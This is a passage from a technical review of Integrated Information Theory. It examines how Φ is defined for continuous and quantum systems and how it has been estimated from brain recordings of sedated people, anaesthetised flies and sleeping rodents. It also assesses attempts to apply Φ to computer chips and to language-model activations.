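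In an earlier version of this objection, critics argued that without a fixed level of detail, IIT's maximum would tend to infinity for a continuous field, and that Φ would never be zero because real interactions always run in both directions. According to *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* (2023), Tononi and his collaborator Christof Koch conceded these points in 2016 but suggested that spacetime may not be fundamentally continuous.

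That suggestion could be right, but the smallest elements would also have to meet IIT's other conditions, such as the absence of memory. The success of field theories does not refute IIT, because a continuous theory can approximate something discrete very well. Physicists often calculate with fields on a grid of points, make the grid finer, and trust the result if it converges. Nobody has shown that Φ converges as the grid is made finer.

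This is therefore an objection of principle, and it matters most to people who accept IIT's claim that experience is identical to a physical structure. A researcher who only wants a useful measure of how a network's parts depend on one another can choose a grain for convenience and state that reason.

### Fields and quantum systems

To solve this problem, Barrett suggests in *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (2014) that consciousness arises from information intrinsic to fundamental fields, and that IIT needs a measure that applies to the configuration of a continuous field. The obvious candidate in the brain is the electromagnetic field, because the brain processes information mostly through electrical signals and physicists regard this field as fundamental. Barrett and colleagues add that it is the only fundamental field that can form complex configurations.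 Neurons would still matter because they shape the field.

Such a theory would have no units to choose and no grains to search over. If the measure used only the field's configuration at one instant, as Barrett and colleagues propose, it would need neither a time step nor a prior over past states. The theory would not require discrete time or a finite set of states, but its measure would still have to give a finite value for a finite region. Barrett's proposal is a hypothesis about what to measure and does not yet include a formula. Barrett and Mediano suggest that requiring a finite value might help narrow down the possible formulas. They also suggest that if IIT instead keeps discrete grains and follows the model of Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, Thurner and Hanel's work on entropies might extend that approach to non-ergodic systems.

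*Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (Albantakis, Prentner and Durham, 2023) adapts part of IIT 4.0 to quantum systems. The main obstacle is entanglement, in which the joint state of two particles cannot be reduced to a separate state for each. As Marshall and colleagues note, even a complete quantum model may then violate conditional independence, so the quantum version has to replace the product rule.

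The quantum version of IIT relaxes conditional independence but still needs a system with a finite number of dimensions, such as quantum logic gates. A quantum bit can be in infinitely many superpositions of 0 and 1, but it has only two dimensions, and measuring it has only two possible outcomes. Two quantum bits have four dimensions, and because this number is finite, the uniform prior has a quantum counterpart, the maximally mixed state, which gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4. A field has infinitely many dimensions and no maximally mixed state, for the same reason that an unbounded voltage has no uniform distribution.

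Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether anyone can make IIT both well-defined and compatible with current physics. They would also want proof that the revised formula is the only one consistent with the axioms, because otherwise the choice of formula would be as arbitrary as the choice of grain.

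## Estimating Φ from brain recordings

To calculate Φ for a brain, researchers estimate the TPM from a recording instead of by intervention, and they choose the grain in advance. They pick four or five signals, turn each into 0s and 1s, fix a time step, and count how often each joint state is followed by each possible next state. PyPhi then calculates Φ from the resulting table.

*An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI* (Nemirovsky, Popiel and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to volunteers under sedation. *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila* (Leung, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) applied it to fruit flies, and *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep* (Onoda, 2026) applied it to sleeping mice and rats. The human and fly studies used IIT 3.0 and the rodent study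 used IIT 4.0, so the rodent values are on a different scale from the others.

| Study | Units | A unit is on when | Time step | Joint states | Average transitions per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemirovsky and colleagues | 5 brain regions | its signal is above its mean | 2 s | 32 | 8 for one person, 130 for all 17 |
| Leung and colleagues | 4 voltage channels | its voltage is above its median | 4 ms | 16 | 140 |
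| Onoda, mice | 4 groups of neurons | any neuron in the group fires | 10–100 ms | 16 | 900 (REM sleep, 50 ms) |
| Onoda, rats | 4 groups of neurons | any neuron in the group fires | 20–300 ms | 16 | 210 (REM sleep, 260 ms) |

The last column follows from the length of the recordings. It is an average, and some rows have far fewer transitions.

### Picking and binarising the signals

Computing time limits the number of signals. Nemirovsky and colleagues estimate that a sixth region would have made their calculation take more than sixty times as long. Leung and colleagues had 15 channels per fly and analysed all 1,365 possible sets of four, treating each set as a separate system. Every such set of signals leaves out thousands or billions of neurons that influence the recorded signals, and this outside influence can produce memory or coupling in the data.

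Binarising provides the finite state space. A neuron that fires has a natural "on" state, but a voltage or a blood-oxygen signal does not, so researchers have to set a threshold. Leung and colleagues used the median, which means every channel is on half the time, both in waking and under anaesthesia. A difference in Φ then can't arise just because the channels are on more often in one condition. A fish has no natural "on" state either, so *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory* calculates Φ at every combination of the settings that define one. This is safer than using a single threshold, because a result that appears at only one setting may be a product of that setting.

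Nemirovsky and colleagues write that Φmax is "limited to discrete Markovian systems consisting of binary elements". The limit to binary elements comes from the standard software, not the theory, and PyPhi's extension for units with more states already existed when they published. Still, they had good practical reasons to binarise. Five regions with three states each have 243 joint states, which would have left an average of about 17 transitions from each joint state, even with the data from all 17 people pooled. The extension also can't compute the original IIT 3.0 value.

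### Fixing the time step

In fMRI, the scanner sets the shortest possible time step, which was two seconds in this study. The signal is also indirect, because it follows changes in blood flow that lag behind neural activity. Nemirovsky and colleagues acknowledge that estimating causal relations at this sampling rate is controversial.

Electrical recordings allow much shorter steps, and there are at least two ways to lengthen them. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* (Leung and Tsuchiya, 2022) compares both on pairs of channels from the same flies. The "skipping" method keeps the state at each millisecond and counts transitions from it to the state some number of milliseconds later. The "downsampling" method averages the voltage over longer bins and then binarises the averages.

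They first tried the methods on a simulated pair of units that influence each other after a delay of ten steps. Both methods correctly gave the highest Φ at ten steps. But in the flies, neither method gave a peak at an intermediate step. As the step grew, Φ tended to fall with skipping and rise with downsampling. A peak appeared, at about 5 milliseconds, only when they used skipping and divided the waking value by the anaesthetised one. Because this peak depends on the method, it is weak evidence that the brain has a preferred timescale.

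Onoda's rule for spikes creates a different problem, because the window also determines how often a group of neurons is on. Suppose a group fires 20 times a second in total, at random moments. It will be on in 18% of 10-millisecond windows, 63% of 50-millisecond windows and 99.8% of 300-millisecond windows. With very short or very long windows, the group rarely changes state, so there are few changes for the other groups to influence. A peak in Φ at a medium-length window may therefore come partly from the firing rate and the rule for being on, rather than from the time neurons take to affect one another.

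None of these studies follows IIT 4.0's rule for choosing the time step. Under that rule, the correct step is the one with the highest φs, whereas Onoda looked for the one with the highest Φ. The rule also requires deriving the table for a longer step from a table for the smallest units, and no recording provides that second table.

### Counting the transitions

If the system was in one state 20 times and moved from it to a particular next state five times, the entry for that transition is 0.25. This method is simple but needs a lot of data. In the sedation study, one person's scan had 245 time points, which gave only 244 transitions for estimating a table of 1,024 entries. Nemirovsky and colleagues found that tables this sparse varied widely between people and gave spurious values of Φ.

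Rows with few observations tend to make a system look more predictable than it is. For example, a unit's next state may be 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the system's current state. If a row contains four observations, there is a one-in-eight chance that the unit has the same value in all four and so appears deterministic. With five such units, the chance that at least one appears deterministic in that row is almost half. Leung and Tsuchiya suggest that this effect may raise Φ. If the units are independent, it cannot lower Φ, because the true value is 0 and Φ cannot be negative.

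More data improves the estimates, but slowly. When the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from eight independent observations has a standard error of about 0.18, and one from 130 has a standard error of about 0.04. Consecutive samples of a slowly changing signal are not independent, so the real errors are larger.

Rare states are a particular problem because IIT uses a uniform prior. When it calculates the chance probability of a state, it gives a row of the transition matrix estimated from three observations the same weight as one estimated from three hundred. Researchers later give rare states little weight when they average Φ, but this does not solve the problem, because the Φ of a common state also depends on the rows for rare ones.

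A state that never occurs in the recording has no row in the transition probability matrix, so the researcher has to supply one. A row of zeros would be a mistake in PyPhi's per-unit format, because it means that every unit is certain to be off next. A uniform row would mean that the state has no influence on what the units do next. The recording provides no evidence for either causal claim.

### Checking for coupling and memory

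PyPhi's per-unit format imposes conditional independence on the data, whether or not it holds. To see how much this changes, Nemirovsky and colleagues first counted transitions between joint states. They then converted the table to the per-unit format and back again, which produces the nearest equivalent without coupling between units. Their measure of the difference is

D = ‖A − B‖ / ‖B‖

where A is the original table, B is the converted one, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a table that satisfies the condition, D is 0. For the two units that always jump together to 00 or 11, every entry of B is 0.25 and every entry of A differs from it by 0.25, so D is 1.

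The fMRI data did not satisfy the condition, and Nemirovsky and colleagues accept that the conversion lost some information in the signals. But D alone doesn't show how serious a violation is, since counting errors make it positive even for independent units. One could judge its size by comparing it with the values of D for recordings of the same length simulated from B.

We would expect a violation here. Regions are grouped into a resting-state network because their activity rises and falls together, and neurons can affect one another many times within two seconds. Pooling data from different people can also create statistical dependence between regions. Suppose that, from the same present state, two regions each switch on with probability 0.9 in half of the people and 0.1 in the other half, independently in each person. In the pooled data, both regions switch on together 41% of the time,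 whereas the product rule gives 25%.

To test for the Markov property, Nemirovsky and colleagues found the most common sequence of three joint states, a, b, c, where c differs from b. They then used a chi-squared test to check whether c followed b equally often regardless of which state came before b. The unit that repeats its state of two steps ago would fail this test, because a 1 always follows the sequence 1, 0 and never follows 0, 0.

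In their discussion, the researchers report a failure only for conditional independence. Passing the Markov test would still be weak evidence of memorylessness, because the test examines only one transition, from b to c, out of 992 possible transitions between different states. There are also reasons to expect memory in these data. The researchers filtered the signals to keep only fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 hertz, the fastest of which take ten seconds, or five images, per cycle. A single image doesn't show whether such a signal is rising or falling. Pooling data from different people also adds memory, because earlier states give clues about whose brain is in the scanner.

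The fly recordings probably have memory as well. Munoz, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, found that the complexity of single channels fell under anaesthesia. The difference grew as they included higher orders of temporal correlation, and a one-step table leaves out that increase.

Leung and Tsuchiya used their simulated pair of units to test how memory affects Φ. They let each delay vary at random between nine, ten and eleven steps, so that no single past moment determined the next state. The peak stayed at ten steps, but with skipping its height fell from about 0.13 to about 0.025. In a version with three units, calculating Φ from only two of them lowered it roughly tenfold with either method. In these simple systems one could still find the right timescale, but the size of Φ was badly wrong. If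 anaesthesia changes the amount of memory or the influence of unrecorded neurons, it could change an estimated Φ without changing integration among the recorded units.

### Sedated volunteers

Nemirovsky and colleagues scanned 17 healthy volunteers before, during and after sedation with the anaesthetic propofol. Under mild sedation the volunteers responded only to loud commands, and under deep sedation they stopped responding. The last scan came after they had recovered enough to answer clearly and quickly.

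The researchers divided the cortex into 11 resting-state networks and reduced each to five regions. They then joined all the volunteers' recordings end to end and estimated one table for each network in each condition. Joining the recordings adds only 16 false transitions between one person and the next, among more than 4,000 real ones, but the differences between people are a bigger concern.

The researchers used PyPhi to calculate Φmax for every state that occurred, then averaged the values, weighting each state by how often it occurred. They also checked the subsets of each network and found that the full set of five regions always had the highest value. This settles which of those five regions belong to the system, but not whether a larger set would have a higher value.

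Average Φmax followed the volunteers' condition most closely in the frontoparietal network, which is involved in cognitive control, and the dorsal attention network. In both, it was lowest in deep sedation and rose significantly in recovery. In the frontoparietal network, it ended higher than before sedation. The default mode network, which is especially active at rest, also had its lowest value in deep sedation, but the fall from waking was not significant. Most of the other networks showed small changes or changes that did not match the volunteers' condition.

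The sizes of the Φmax values fit IIT less well. They were highest overall in the part of the sensorimotor network associated with the mouth, where sedation made no significant difference, and lowest in the default mode network. Nemirovsky and colleagues reasonably describe size and sensitivity to sedation as two separate features of a network. But if Φmax measured consciousness, proponents of IIT would need to explain why a network kept a high value in unresponsive people.

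As a control, they shuffled the time points of each recording 50 times. Average Φmax dropped sharply, so the original values depended on the order of the states and did not come only from counting errors in a table of that size. They also made 100 artificial networks per condition by combining regions from different networks. All the real networks except the default mode network scored higher than these.

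Neither control isolates integration. Shuffling time points destroys each region's dependence both on its own past and on other regions. A stricter control would shift the regions' signals in time relative to one another, which keeps each region's own dynamics but breaks the dependence between regions.

The significance tests also probably make the differences look more certain than they are. Nemirovsky and colleagues obtained 17 values for each network and condition by leaving out a different person each time, so any two of the pooled recordings had 15 people in common. They used the variation among these values as the standard error, but for an ordinary average over 17 people, such variation is only about a quarter of the true standard error.

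Simpler statistics gave similar results. Causal density, which averages how much each region's past helps to predict another region, also tracked sedation in the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks, and in two others. The average correlation between regions tracked sedation in every network but one. Nemirovsky and colleagues regard the more selective pattern of Φmax as an advantage because they expect some networks to matter more for consciousness than others. The same pattern could instead mean that Φmax is less sensitive.

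### Anaesthetised flies and sleeping people

Leung and colleagues had better data in some respects. They used a probe that recorded voltages across the brains of 13 fruit flies, first awake and then under the anaesthetic isoflurane. They divided 18 seconds of recording from each condition into eight segments of 2.25 seconds, and estimated a separate table for each segment and each set of four channels, without needing to pool flies.

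Averaged over the sets of channels, Φ was significantly lower under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies. Φ fell across the whole brain, which the researchers interpret as a sign of feedback between regions, because a system whose signals travel only forwards has a Φ of 0. This inference holds when the wiring is known, but in a recording, unrecorded common inputs and counting errors can also produce a positive Φ.

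The φ values of single channels fell more under anaesthesia than those of larger groups, and they distinguished it from waking about as well as Φ did. Leung and colleagues had expected the opposite, since anaesthetics disrupt communication over long distances. They suggest that the single-channel values may reflect how strongly each channel depends on its own past. If so, a simple measure of how similar a channel's voltage is to its value a few milliseconds earlier might capture much of the same difference.

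In *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep*, Onoda and Akama (2024) fitted a linear model to fMRI recordings, without binarising the data or counting transitions. They calculated Φ_G, which is a proxy for Φ, not an estimate of it. The recordings came from 33 volunteers, and the researchers sorted the sessions by whether the volunteer was mostly awake, mostly in the lightest stage of sleep (N1) or mostly in the next stage (N2).

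Φ_G did not differ between the groups in the original images, which were recorded every 2.13 seconds. It was lower in N2 than in waking only after Onoda and Akama interpolated the signals to about three values for every original one. Interpolation adds no new measurements, so this result is fragile, and they call for repeating the study with images recorded at a faster rate.

### Spikes in sleeping mice and rats

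Onoda's later study uses the spikes of individual neurons instead of blood flow or mixed voltages. The data come from existing recordings of the primary visual cortex in 19 mice, with about 78 neurons per session, and the frontal cortex in 11 rats, with about 42. The recordings cover waking, REM sleep and non-REM (NREM) sleep. People often have vivid dreams in REM sleep and report dreams less often in NREM sleep.

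Onoda grouped the mouse neurons by cortical layer and then, as a comparison, divided them at random into four groups 100 times. Onoda used separate tables for waking, NREM sleep and REM sleep to calculate Φ for each of the 16 states, and assigned each moment of the recording the Φ of its state.

Φ was highest with windows of about 50 milliseconds. Its highest value in NREM sleep was significantly lower than in waking and occurred at a shorter window. Firing rates alone don't explain the shorter window, because neurons fired less in NREM sleep and a group that fires less needs a longer window to be on equally often. The fall in Φ remained when Onoda used equal lengths of recording for each condition. Φ was close to zero when the order of the states was random.

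The random groups gave a similar result, with lower Φ in NREM sleep than in waking at 50 milliseconds. Onoda concludes that the effect does not depend on the layers. We would also expect this similarity if all four groups mainly sampled the activity of one larger population. In that case the groups would share an input that the table leaves out, and conditional independence would probably fail. The study controls for data length, the order of states and firing rate, but not for conditional independence or the Markov property.

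To control for firing rate in the mouse data, Onoda deleted spikes at random until the average rates matched in all three conditions. Φ in NREM sleep was then no longer significantly different from Φ in waking, but Φ in REM sleep was still significantly lower. This is awkward for IIT, which predicts a high Φ in REM sleep because dreams occur then. The control may be too strict, since deleting spikes also weakens real connections, and it removes more spikes from waking, when the rates are highest. But without it, one can't tell how much of the original difference came from neurons firing less.

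NREM sleep includes OFF-periods, when most of the neurons fall silent together. In the mice, these lasted 175 milliseconds on average. Φ was much lower in OFF-periods than in the ON-periods between them, falling sharply when an OFF-period began and rising sharply when it ended. The method is partly responsible for this sharpness, because it gives each of the 16 states one fixed Φ for the whole of NREM sleep, and the system will mostly be in the state 0000 during a silent period. The graph therefore mainly shows that 0000 has a lower Φ than the states around it, rather than separately tracking how connections change from moment to moment.

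In the rats, the sign of the difference depended on the window:

| Window | Φ in NREM sleep compared with waking |
|---|---|
| Below 100 ms | Higher |
| Above 200 ms | Lower |

Φ was highest at 100 milliseconds in NREM sleep and at 260 milliseconds in REM sleep. In waking, it was still rising at 300 milliseconds, the longest window tested. Onoda compared the three states at 240 to 280 milliseconds, around the REM peak. Φ was clearly lower in NREM sleep than in REM sleep. It was also lower in NREM sleep than in waking, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.035, or 0.049 after equalising the firing rates, but neither value would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 after correction for three comparisons.

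The choice of window matters here because IIT's rule would select a grain for each condition separately, so it would not measure NREM sleep at the REM peak. Comparing each condition at its own best window, as Onoda did for the mice, would be closer to the theory, although the waking peak in rats may lie beyond 300 milliseconds.

Firing rate was also closely correlated with Φ across the rat sessions in waking (0.82) and REM sleep (0.79), but there was no significant correlation in NREM sleep. The waking correlation accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in Φ between sessions, so comparing two animals by their Φ would be risky even if both were awake and the recordings used the same window.

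Onoda contrasts the frontal result with a 2025 fMRI study of sleeping people by Onoda, Miyauchi and colleagues, in which Φ fell during NREM sleep only towards the back of the cortex. Onoda suggests that fMRI averages away the fine causal structure of the frontal cortex. That is possible, but the two studies also differ in species, units, and time step, and changing the window was enough to reverse the result in the rats.

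Onoda lists two main limitations. Four groups are too few to search for the set of neurons that might form the conscious system, and recordings from one area of cortex leave out its exchanges with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The results therefore describe local circuits, whereas losing consciousness involves the whole brain.

### Observed tables and changing mechanisms

Transitions counted from a recording are observations, but Φ is defined from the results of interventions. Leung and colleagues give the example of two unconnected flies that receive identical stimulation. A transition table made from both recordings could give the pair a positive Φ. They argue that observation and intervention can give the same table if researchers have identified the right units, states and time step and the system visits all its states. Their example shows that the system must also be free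 of hidden common inputs.

Recordings of equal length can produce tables of unequal quality. A brain that spends much of its time in one or two states leaves few observations for the other rows, and sedation or sleep can change how long it spends in each state. Reporting the number of visits to each row and recalculating Φ on random halves of the data would show how much this affects the estimate.

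The TPM is meant to describe a system's mechanisms, so one TPM should cover both sleep and waking if the brain's mechanisms stay the same and only its states differ. Researchers who estimate a separate TPM for each condition are treating the mechanisms as having changed.

There is a good argument for using separate tables for waking and sleep. Sleep changes the chemical signals that reach the cortex from outside the recorded neurons. IIT 4.0 holds outside units fixed when it calculates effects, so the same neurons can have a different table when the background changes. For example, the pair that exchanges values only when a third unit, C, is on would need separate tables if C were on throughout waking and off throughout sleep. Under the 2023 formula, the pair's φs would be 2 ibits in waking and 0 in sleep.

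The argument holds only if the background stays constant within each condition. It probably doesn't in NREM sleep, because the cortex switches between ON- and OFF-periods, often within a fraction of a second. A single NREM table then mixes at least two regimes, just as a single table for C on and C off would. The waking table may mix fewer regimes or different ones. Some of the difference in Φ between waking and sleep could therefore reflect how much each table mixes regimes.

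Average Φ can fall during sleep because the Φ of each state has changed, or because the brain spends more time in states with a low Φ. Researchers could separate the two effects by combining the waking table with the proportions of time spent in each state during sleep, and the sleep table with the waking proportions. This would show whether a reported fall depends on treating sleep as a change of mechanism, though the tables would still be observed rather than causal.

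## Applying Φ to artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks avoid two of the worst problems with brain recordings, because researchers can read every value in the network and can set any of those values and run the network again. But they must first choose which of three candidate systems the TPM should describe.

One candidate is the chip, whose units are physical parts such as logic gates and memory cells. Another is the network as a computation. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit combines the numbers it receives into a new number, its activation. These units exist in the program, and the same circuits on a chip may compute many of them in turn. The last candidate is a recorded series of activations, which a researcher can treat like a brain recording.

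| System | Units | Finite number of states? | Memoryless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Logic gates and memory cells | Yes | Yes, if the units include every memory cell |
| Computation | Activations | Yes, on a digital computer | Yes, if the state includes everything the network can look back to |
| Recorded activations | Whatever the researcher extracts | Yes, on a digital computer | Usually not |

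### Why IIT's authors count only the chip

Under IIT, only something with cause–effect power can be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a simulation has no causal structure because it is virtual, so only the computer running it could be conscious. *Consciousness* (2014) compares a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. Under IIT, a silicon brain would still be conscious if its physical parts had a causal structure like that of a real brain.

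As *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out, whether a computer is conscious under IIT then doesn't depend on the program it runs, even if that program perfectly simulates a human brain. A particular language model therefore has no Φ of its own, because Φ belongs to the chip, which can also run unrelated programs such as a spreadsheet.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this view on a computer small enough to analyse. They designed a stored-program computer to simulate a target system of four binary units. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe the design, which has 117 units. Some registers hold the simulated state and others hold the target's TPM. A selector circuit combines the two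 to find the next state, and a clock controls when the registers change. The computer needs eight updates to simulate each step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states.

The target forms a single system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of AI consciousness, gives its Φ as 391.25 ibits. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and breaks up into 24 small systems, none with a Φ above 6. When Findlay and colleagues had the computer simulate a second target with a very different cause–effect structure, the computer's own structure hardly changed.

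Marshall and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to modular design and to bottlenecks through which many signals must pass. A clock alone can reduce the φs of the whole to 0. If the clock drives the other parts and nothing affects the clock, cutting the connections into it makes no difference.

This analysis covers one simple design. Marshall and colleagues argue that larger computers of the same type would fragment too, and that grouping gates into larger units doesn't help. They leave open whether neuromorphic chips, which imitate the parallel wiring of the brain, could have a high Φ. They propose deriving such a chip's TPM from its design, then looking for faster ways to calculate φs, because the usual shortcuts don't work without bottlenecks. The graphics processors that run most language models are also highly parallel, so the result for the 117-unit computer can't be assumed to apply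 to them.

The contrast between the target and the computer also depends on the 2023 formula. The target is deterministic, so its φs would be 0 too under the 2026 revision. In their overview of IIT, Tononi and Boly (2025) also require each elementary unit to have two states with nonzero probability, which rules out full determinism. Marshall and colleagues plan to add randomness to both the target and the neuromorphic chip.

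Ordinary chips are a harder case, because engineers make them as predictable as they can. If a chip has a billion units and each makes an error once in 10^15 updates, the next state of the whole chip is certain to within about one in a million. Its revised φs therefore cannot exceed about 0.0000014 ibits, however its parts are connected.

People who think consciousness depends on computation will say that the chip is the wrong system to analyse. Chandaria and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about which level of description matters. In their illustrative assessments of current language models, the credence that a model is capable of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending partly on how much weight each level gets. But someone who favours the computational level has no obvious reason to use Φ there, since it was derived in IIT as a measure of physical cause–effect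 power.

### Why feed-forward networks score zero

In a strictly feed-forward network, signals never return to a unit they have already passed through. Suppose A feeds B, and B feeds nothing. IIT's search for the weakest cut includes the cut from B to A. No connection runs in that direction, so the cut changes no probabilities and φs is 0. φs is also 0 for a feed-forward network with any number of layers, and for every group of units within it, because a cut from later units to earlier ones never severs a connection. A single unit also has a φs of 0, because it has no connection to itself.

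A feed-forward network can perform the same function as a network with loops. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents an example from IIT of functionally equivalent networks, each with three binary units. In the same state, one is a single system with six distinctions and a high Φ, while another has a φs of 0 and splits into two smaller systems. Testing what such networks do therefore cannot reveal which has the higher Φ.

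A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. During that calculation, signals pass only from the first layer to the last, so language models are often described as feed-forward. But when the model writes, each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so the last layer affects the first one step later. If one treats the layers as the same units at every step, the network has a loop. The loop is narrow, because a token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits. When the model only reads, the next token comes from outside and there is no loop.

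Under IIT, this doesn't settle the matter, because the relevant units are physical parts of the chip. A chip has loops even when the program it runs is feed-forward, since its memory cells hold their values and its circuits write results back to them. The argument against consciousness in computers therefore has to rest on how the hardware breaks up into smaller systems.

### How many states a digital network has

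A digital computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits, so each activation has finitely many possible values. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536. Two 16-bit units have about 4.3 billion joint states, and their full TPM has about 1.8 × 10^19 entries, which would fill 18 million terabytes at one byte per entry. The table is still finite, so the apparent continuity of activations doesn't prevent anyone from defining Φ for a digital network.

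A deterministic network needs less space because the table only has to list each state's successor. For two units, this table takes about 17 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, but each further unit multiplies the number of rows by 65,536. A layer with 4,096 activations, a common size in the smaller language models, has up to about 10^19,728 states.

The finite set of values also provides a uniform prior, but one concentrated near zero, because computers usually store activations as floating-point numbers, which are packed more closely there. In the standard 16-bit format, almost half of the values, and therefore almost half of the prior, lie between −1 and 1, while the rest extend to about 65,500 in each direction. Converting the network to 8-bit integers would space the values evenly and change the prior, even if the network's outputs stayed nearly the same. The prior thus depends on the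 number format, just as it depends on the choice of bins for a voltage.

### When a language model is memoryless

A language model's text generation is memoryless if the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The model calculates the probabilities of the next token from this state alone, and adding the chosen token gives the next state. Conditional independence also holds, since only one new token is drawn at each step and the earlier tokens stay the same.

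The resulting table is useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. A growing text never returns to an earlier context, so one can't estimate the probabilities by counting repeated visits. If each position in the text counts as a unit, φs is 0, because later tokens don't change earlier ones.

A process defined by the activations of one layer is usually not memoryless. For example, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" end in the same token, but what follows depends on the country. A language model handles this with attention, which uses stored activations from earlier tokens. A layer's next activations therefore depend on the new token and on stored values from the layers below, and its present activations need not determine either. Including all the stored values in the state would make the process memoryless,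 but the state would then be about as large as the context.

Four binary signals extracted from a layer of 4,096 numbers can distinguish only 16 different pasts, so they cannot encode much of the context, even though the full layer may.

### Li's search for consciousness in activations

*Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States* (Li, 2025) analysed four such signals. Li accepts that a language model itself cannot be conscious, but asks whether the sequence of its activations might still show signs of an experience.

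The material came from an earlier study in which people answered theory-of-mind questions, which test whether someone can work out what others believe or intend. The questions involved hints, false beliefs, irony and short stories, and each answer had a score. Li reasoned that if the activations reflected conscious experience, higher-scoring answers should have a higher Φ.

The procedure, which Li largely borrowed from Nemirovsky and colleagues' fMRI study, had five steps:

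1. Li fed the questions and the human answers into four open models (LLaMA3.1-8B, LLaMA3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B) and recorded activations from up to 13 layers of each.
2. For each token of an answer, Li calculated a weighted average of the question's activations, with more weight on question tokens whose activations resembled those of the answer token.
3. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of signals that vary most, reduced the 4,096 or 8,192 dimensions to four.
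4. Li binarised each component at its mean, which gave 16 joint states, and treated each token as one time step.
5. Li counted the transitions and used PyPhi to calculate average values of Φmax and Φ for the full set of four units.

Individual answers were too short for this, so Li joined answers that had the same score. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini also wrote variations on the human answers until each group had at least 1,000 words. Li then tried series of 50 to 1,000 tokens, in steps of 50, drawing answers at random each time. Li chose the series that came closest to conditional independence among those that passed a test for the Markov property.

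A positive result had to meet three criteria. Better answers had to have a higher Φ for more than 80% of the questions in a task, the difference had to be statistically significant, and the IIT measures had to predict scores better than a simple summary of the same activations. Li built this summary from the first and last tokens of each passage.

Li obtained 165,365 usable series. In the main analysis, no combination of model, layer and task met all three criteria. Four cases, all in the deeper layers of LLaMA3.1-8B, met the first two, but in each of them the IIT measures failed the third. Li concludes that these activations show no statistically significant sign of consciousness.

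Two cases, both from the last layer of Mixtral-8x7B on the short stories, met all three criteria, but only in a control that shuffled the order of the activation dimensions. Li calls them a tentative indication of consciousness, which seems far too strong. If every token had the same new order, the shuffle could not affect the four components, except perhaps by swapping 0 and 1. The difference from the main analysis would then come from which answers the random search picked. If the order varied between answers, the components would mix unrelated dimensions. PyPhi had also rejected many of the Mixtral tables under IIT 4.0. With so many combinations of model, layer and task, a few are likely to meet the criteria by chance.

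Li justifies the binarisation by saying that Φmax and Φ "remain restricted to discrete Markovian systems composed of binary elements". This is wrong about binary elements, as is the similar statement in the fMRI study, because neither definition requires them.

IIT's newer argument for two-state units doesn't apply here, because it concerns physical units and a principal component is not one. Two levels per component were still more practical, because three would have given 81 joint states instead of 16, and the data were already sparse.

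### What is wrong with the tables

The longest series gives only about 62 transitions per row of the TPM, and the shortest gives about three. As in the brain studies, sparse rows can distort Φ, so a difference in Φ between a short series for one score and a long series for another could be unrelated to the answers. Li regards differences in length as partly a feature of the experience that the activations might encode, but length also affects the size of the counting error.

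The search also weakens the test for the Markov property. Suppose the process has memory and the test detects it in nine out of ten series. If a researcher draws 20 independent series, there is about an 88% chance that at least one passes. Short series pass more easily because they contain less evidence. Li's limit for conditional independence was also very loose. Any series passed if its D, the measure from the fMRI study, was below 100%, the value for two units that always jump together.

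The four components are a further problem, because Li calculated them separately for each joined series. The high-scoring and low-scoring answers therefore have different units, even in the same layer of the same model. Each component is also a weighted sum of thousands of dimensions, and none corresponds to a physical part of the chip.

The transitions also do not describe how the network acts on itself. The models processed human answers, so each new token came from outside the network. Li notes that a model always gives the same activations for the same input, so the probabilities in the table come from variation in the text. The averaging in the second step also handles each answer token without using the result for the previous one. A positive Φ could therefore arise from patterns in how people write.

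The link between scores and consciousness is also doubtful. All the people who wrote the original answers were conscious, and IIT does not imply that someone who misses a hint is less conscious than someone who gets it. Whether or not Φ differs between good and bad answers, the result is therefore little evidence about consciousness in language models.

### Other calculations on artificial networks

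Two other papers calculate IIT quantities for artificial systems but obtain their tables in very different ways. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (Akbari, Sameti and colleagues, 2026) uses these quantities to train language models. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) studies simulated agents with tiny internal models.

| Work | Source of the TPM | Markov property | Conditional independence |
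|---|---|---|---|
| Findlay and colleagues | Design of a 117-unit computer | Built in | Built in |
| Li | Counts from 50 to about 1,000 tokens | Series selected to pass a test | Series selected for the smallest violation |
| Akbari and colleagues | Counts from a model's output | Assumed | Assumed |
| Langer and colleagues | Agent's learned model, with 2 to 4 binary units | Built in | Imposed on the model |

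Akbari and colleagues use Li's method of reducing and binarising activations, and repeat that units in IIT are binary. They count transitions between consecutive tokens of a model's output and use the result as a reward in training. A reward based on Φ had limited success, so they switched to ii, adding the cause and effect values for every token. Models trained with this reward gave answers up to 31% shorter, with accuracy close to the original.

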